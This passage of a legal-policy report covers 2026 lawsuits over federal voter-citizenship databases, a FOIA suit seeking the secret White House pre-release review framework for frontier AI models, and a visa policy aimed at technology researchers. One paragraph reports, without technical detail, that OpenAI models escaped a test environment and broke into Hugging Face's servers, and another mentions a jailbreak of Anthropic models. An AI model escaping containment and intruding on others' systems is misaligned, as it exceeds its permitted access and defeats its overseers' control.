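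On 15 October the plaintiffs asked for a conference with the judge and attached letters that the department had sent to California and Los Angeles. The next day the department appealed and asked for a stay, which would let the programme continue during the appeal. Sooknanan had not ruled on that request by 24 October. *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the midterms the administration claimed to have found more than 20,000 registered voters in California who might not be citizens, and wanted officials to set their ballots aside. On the eve of the election, a judge in a separate case, in which Protect Democracy was not counsel, ordered federal agencies to stop sending election officials lists of suspected noncitizens. The government's lawyers admitted in that case that the lists had wrongly flagged many citizens, according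 to *Judge blocks Trump administration scheme to disenfranchise voters* (2026) by CREW, which represented the plaintiffs.

Protect Democracy's announcement called the programme a "surveil-and-purge" database. The court's findings bear out "purge" and give some support to "surveil", since they show that one agency passed voter files to another for possible investigations. They do not establish that anyone used AI. The known method is to match names and numbers against SAVE. The complaint by Common Cause (2026) alleged that the department also planned to give voter data to unnamed private contractors, and ICE asked in August for vendors who could compile voter rolls and voting histories from every state for "fraud detection and data segmentation". That work could well involve AI, but ICE had published only a request for information, an early step before any contract.

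### State Citizenship Lists

The third suit challenges a plan to compile lists of eligible citizens from federal records. On 31 March 2026 President Trump ordered Homeland Security to produce a "State Citizenship List" for every state, naming the confirmed citizens who live there and will be over 18 at the next federal election. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit represented by Protect Democracy and CREW, sued on 31 August in federal court in Maryland. The defendants are USCIS, its parent department Homeland Security, the Social Security Administration and the State Department.

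A Homeland Security memo of 8 June set out two stages. First, state election officials would use an online portal to download separate files from USCIS, the Social Security Administration and the State Department. The files would contain names, dates of birth and each agency's identifying numbers. Homeland Security would then combine this information into a single list for each state. The states were to have the lists at least 60 days before the election, which meant by 4 September.

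A woman might get a Social Security number as a permanent resident, become a citizen ten years later and register to vote. Social Security's file may still describe her as a noncitizen, because it records her status when she applied for the number and does not update automatically. If Homeland Security relies on that file, her name will be missing from the list. The president's order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting officials who issue ballots to ineligible people. A cautious clerk therefore has a reason to withhold her ballot until she proves her citizenship, even though the order does not directly tell her county to refuse her one. She may not find out about the error in time, because the June memo postponed until "later in 2026" the portal where citizens could check and correct their records.

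Other citizens face similar risks. Social Security did not consistently record citizenship until 1981, so its data on people over 45 are incomplete. Some people born abroad to American parents never obtained a certificate of citizenship, and SAVE may be unable to confirm their citizenship. The lists also depend on where people live, which no federal database reliably tracks. The Postal Service has said that as many as 40% of people who move do not give it their new address.

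EPIC claims that the agencies are sharing records without consent or the required notice, that the Social Security Act forbids much of the sharing, and that the president is taking over a power that belongs to the states and Congress. It points out that, according to Social Security's own manual, the agency has no legal authority to give Homeland Security information about US citizens. Under the June memo, the portal was originally due about 30 June, 22 days after the memo's date, which would have been too soon for a 30-day notice even if the agencies had published one immediately.

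The government says the lists are needed to keep noncitizens from voting, and the memo relies on a federal statute about sharing citizenship and immigration information. In October the Justice Department added that the portal would work much like SAVE, answering states' requests about individual voters. Knutson (2026), in *Judge to rule on Trump's bid to create voter eligibility lists*, another Democracy Docket article, notes that this differs greatly from the June memo, under which states would receive lists whether or not they asked. The difference could decide the case, because EPIC argues that the statute allows Homeland Security to answer questions about citizenship but not to send out that information without a request.

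The administration missed its September deadline and promised the plaintiffs 48 hours' notice before launching the portal. Jules Torti, a lawyer at Protect Democracy, told NPR that the delay would bring "additional chaos" because the lists would arrive even closer to the election. At a hearing in late September, Judge Paula Xinis pressed the Justice Department, which refused to give details of how Homeland Security was making the lists. She ordered the department to tell her immediately if it planned to release the lists. By 3 October both sides had filed their arguments, but Xinis had not ruled on whether the lists were lawful. No court was preventing the agencies from compiling them.

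*Challenging the Trump administration's threats to voting rights* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's summary of the case, refers to a "massive centralized database". That phrase fits the combined lists better than the first stage of the portal, which would offer each agency's file separately. The summary also says that the government plans to "compel" states to use the lists. This goes further than the order's text, though the threat of prosecution could have much the same effect. None of EPIC's legal claims depends on AI.

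### Standing and the Supreme Court

Standing has been a serious issue in both voter cases, although neither had failed on it by October 2026. In the Justice Department case, Common Cause (2026) claimed standing based on harm to its own work, the loss of information it was legally entitled to receive, and injuries to its members. To rule on the merits, Sooknanan had to accept that at least one plaintiff had standing. The Justice Department can raise the question again on appeal.

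The Supreme Court's ruling of 24 August bears most directly on the EPIC case. It concerned a group of states' challenge to the same March order, including its directives on postal ballots and the citizenship lists. A lower court had blocked key parts of the order in 23 states and the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court lifted that block 6–3, so the agencies could resume work on the lists. *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (Otto, 2026) reports that the majority held that the states lacked standing because the order only instructed officials within the executive branch, and any harm would come from what Homeland Security "might" do later. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan replied that the states faced a concrete and imminent injury, and that the ruling "merely postpones adjudication".

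EPIC sued a week later, challenging the June memo, a specific decision to share data, instead of the president's order. It also bases its case on the privacy its members lose when agencies pool their records, whether or not a state ever uses the lists. One member, Lorraine Kisselburgh, a university lecturer in Indiana, describes anger and a fear of data theft. EPIC says in its complaint that such disclosure would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person", the traditional legal test for invasion of privacy. The wording matters because the Supreme Court compares intangible injuries with harms that courts have long recognised. The government could still answer that an unlaunched portal has disclosed nothing to the states, but EPIC alleges that the agencies are already sharing data among themselves.

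A later Supreme Court ruling may be a greater obstacle. It let the administration keep using the expanded SAVE system, which Sooknanan had declared unlawful in June, and the Justice Department argues that the ruling should also defeat EPIC's suit. Sooknanan still ruled against the department's own voter programme in October. She could distinguish between a state choosing to check its voters and a federal department collecting the rolls and pressing states to remove people. EPIC needs Xinis to make a similar distinction between answering a state's question and sending the state a list it never requested.

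## Lawsuits over secret AI rules and the freedom to study technology

In September 2026 Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for records of how the government reviews frontier AI models before their release. Standing to sue, a serious issue in its suits over voter data, is rarely an obstacle in such cases, because anyone whose request for government records goes unmet may sue for them. The harder question is how much the government may keep secret about a programme that touches on national security. Another suit, filed in March, challenges a visa policy aimed at people who study technology companies.

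### Executive Order 14409

The review stems from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, and the order focuses on that kind of risk. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold, which is also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other security and science officials, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the same director also helps set the standard.

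Under the framework, a participating developer brings a covered model to the government before release, and the government gets up to 30 days of access before any other outsider. "Trusted partners", organisations that agencies select with industry for early access, get the model next, followed by the public. The framework should also set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property for the period of government access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

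Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects further details from press reports. The framework reportedly excludes open-source models. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's own employees could use it only under restrictions. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed.

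By its own terms, the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any such requirement unless a statute supported it, and the order cites none. Doubts about the word "voluntary" come mostly from what the government did ten days after the signing.

### The events behind the lawsuit

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) described the effects in a letter to the administration. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Officials did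 not disclose their reason, which later accounts described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and BIS lifted the controls on 30 June.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) stresses that Anthropic had only ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. The group's earlier letter to the agencies, *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), said less precisely that the department had ordered a worldwide suspension. The order was about foreign nationals, and the worldwide shutdown was its practical result. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questioned whether the export rules fit the case at all. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS rescinded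 it under Trump in May 2025.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the restriction. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after Anthropic's experience no developer can safely refuse such a request, so the framework is voluntary in name only. The pressure on OpenAI was probably real, but the episode is weak evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until five weeks later.

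The order also led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities from across industries and coordinates checking and repairing them. The White House announced it on 14 July. In the announcement, it did not name any participating company or give the terms of participation or the programme's legal authority. The programme relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share such reports. A senior official conceded that without the act the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". When Protect Democracy sued, those protections were due to expire on 30 September, although the Senate had voted to extend them to 11 December.

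On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. The official reportedly said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

### The request and the lawsuit

Before Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966, the public had no legal right to federal agencies' records, according to the Knight Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*. Under the act, anyone may request a record, and the agency normally has 20 business days to respond. It may withhold information covered by the act's exemptions, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit usually has to provide a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. The index describes each withheld record and gives the legal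 reason for withholding it, so that the requester can challenge the decision without seeing the record.

Agencies often miss the deadline. The Knight Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. An organisation qualifies for expedited processing, which puts its request ahead of others, if its main activity is disseminating information and it can show an urgent need to inform the public about something the government is doing. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite.

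On 7 August Protect Democracy sent matching requests to BIS, the Treasury, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It asked for the terms of the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the companies involved in each, and the legal authority for each. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, which the group treated as a refusal to expedite the request. BIS and the Treasury did not reply within ten days, and OSTP asked the group to deliver its request by other means.

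Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for preliminary relief that would force the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and release the records by the end of the month. It argued that the records would soon be out of date, because Congress was about to decide on GOLD EAGLE's legal protections and each new frontier model was undergoing a review that outsiders could not examine. It also cited an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts of the incident about six weeks later, but the evaluators could not tell whether the government's review tested for such behaviour.

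Judges have sometimes ordered quick disclosure on similar grounds, including in a 2006 case about warrantless wiretapping, though Protect Democracy conceded that such orders are uncommon. The group had also sued very quickly. By its own account, three of the agencies had until 4 September to respond in full, and it had redelivered its request to OSTP only a week earlier, so its claim over the failure to expedite was stronger than its claim over the missing records.

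The first records arrived by mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus (2026) described 132 pages so heavily redacted that they showed little beyond the names of two officials in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for wider lists of companies that agencies had invited or considered.

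### Sixty withheld pages

On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the Vaughn index lists:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
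| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement in September. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus she expected to agree on a production schedule. A schedule alone would not require the government to release exempt records, so the refusal was not necessarily a breach.

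Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security reasons. ONCD claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, or with the executive order, which classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. Protect Democracy had relied on both when it told the court that it was not seeking classified information.

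The remark helps the group but does not settle the matter, because it came from an unnamed official through the press and only implied that the framework was unclassified. Agencies can also classify a document after someone has requested it, though under stricter procedures. The outcome may therefore depend on who classified the framework and when. If the government classified it after 7 August, it will have to explain why a text it had already discussed with selected companies needed to become secret.

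Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and ONCD cites the same 2015 act that supports GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the act's protections are for companies that share information. The government wrote the framework, so it is hard to see why the act would cover the whole text. The argument might be stronger for the messages about trusted partners, which draw on material from companies, but a customer list is not obviously information about a cyber threat.

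Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, is probably the government's best argument for withholding those messages. ONCD says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes, and businesses normally keep such lists private. Protect Democracy wants the names because secret selection could hide favouritism. That is a good reason, but the public interest in disclosure is not a factor under the exemption. A better reply would be that the government's decision about whom to approve is its own information, even if the names first came from a company. The dates also show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

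Exemption 5 protects privileged communications, including advice to the president, legal advice and internal deliberation. It fits the draft order, which includes discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch. It fits the finished framework less well, because the privilege for deliberation covers discussion before a decision and generally not the rules an agency then applies, and because three companies had already seen a draft.

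The government offered that draft order as its only record on the legal authority for the two programmes. This partly supports Protect Democracy's complaint that neither has a stated legal basis, though the agencies may have interpreted the narrowed request strictly. The index lists no participation terms for GOLD EAGLE.

ONCD also says it cannot separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. In an unrelated case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado repeated the usual rule that agencies must disclose non-exempt passages unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones. A seven-page framework very likely contains some procedural steps that could be published without harm, and a judge could read all 60 pages privately in an afternoon. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

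### Openness and security

Both left and right have pressed for the framework to be published. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups sent the president a letter asking him to release it. The signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The groups argued that secrecy favours the largest companies over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see the rules before it writes its own. Protect Democracy did not sign the letter, which does not mention its lawsuit.

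The signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. For example, a developer that knew the benchmark in detail could tune a model to fall just below the threshold, and hackers could learn from a list of trusted partners which organisations had access to a powerful unreleased model. Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark, but it did ask for the partners, so its request carries some risk. Neither concern is a reason to keep the public from knowing what a company must do during a review or whether it can challenge the result. The five senators also accepted that officials might have been responding to real dangers, but warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

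Protect Democracy says it wants frontier models to undergo rigorous testing, but it objects to secret criteria. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies could use such criteria to favour some and punish others. In August a federal judge ruled that the government's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Protect Democracy, which had campaigned for the company, can cite the ruling in support of its fear, but the ruling is not evidence that officials have abused the framework.

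An accord that the White House reached with AI companies on 29 September did not bring the framework into the open. Two weeks later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

### Visas for technology researchers

Protect Democracy and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed the visa case on 9 March 2026 for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study technology companies and their effects. Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) describes a policy of denying or revoking visas, and detaining and deporting people, because of their work. The plaintiffs say it targets noncitizen researchers,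 advocates, fact-checkers and the trust and safety workers who deal with harmful content on online platforms. The government says the policy protects Americans from online "censorship" and has reportedly applied it to people it considers "complicit".

The case concerns social media more than AI, but the two overlap. Fact-checkers and researchers produced much of the evidence about how deepfakes spread in elections, and platforms rely on trust and safety staff to deal with them.

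The coalition claims that the policy punishes people for their perceived viewpoints, is too vague, and violates the Administrative Procedure Act. Its First Amendment claim relies partly on its American members' right to hear from and work with foreign colleagues, because foreigners abroad generally have no constitutional right to enter the country. But in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court considered the rights of Americans who wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist speak and upheld the refusal to admit him because the government had given a legitimate reason. The coalition could also win on its vagueness or Administrative Procedure Act claims.

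The government reads the policy narrowly and disputes the coalition's standing. The narrow reading supports the challenge to standing, because independent researchers' fear of a policy that does not reach them is much weaker as a legal injury. The coalition answered with sworn statements from researchers, including one identified only as "CITR Member A". The coalition says fear has led some people to cut back their work, withdraw from public advocacy or reconsider staying in the United States. The Knight Institute also argued that a State Department memo confirmed the policy's "unbounded scope".

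On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. The coalition had asked for a stay under section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court put an agency's action on hold while reviewing it. Judges apply much the same test as for a preliminary injunction, which includes whether the plaintiff is likely to win. The stay therefore implies that Boasberg thought the coalition probably had standing and a good chance of winning at least one claim.

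The coalition later asked him to clarify the order. He granted part of the request and called for further arguments, which suggests that the stay's scope was uncertain. As of 27 October, the Knight Institute's list of filings showed no appeal.
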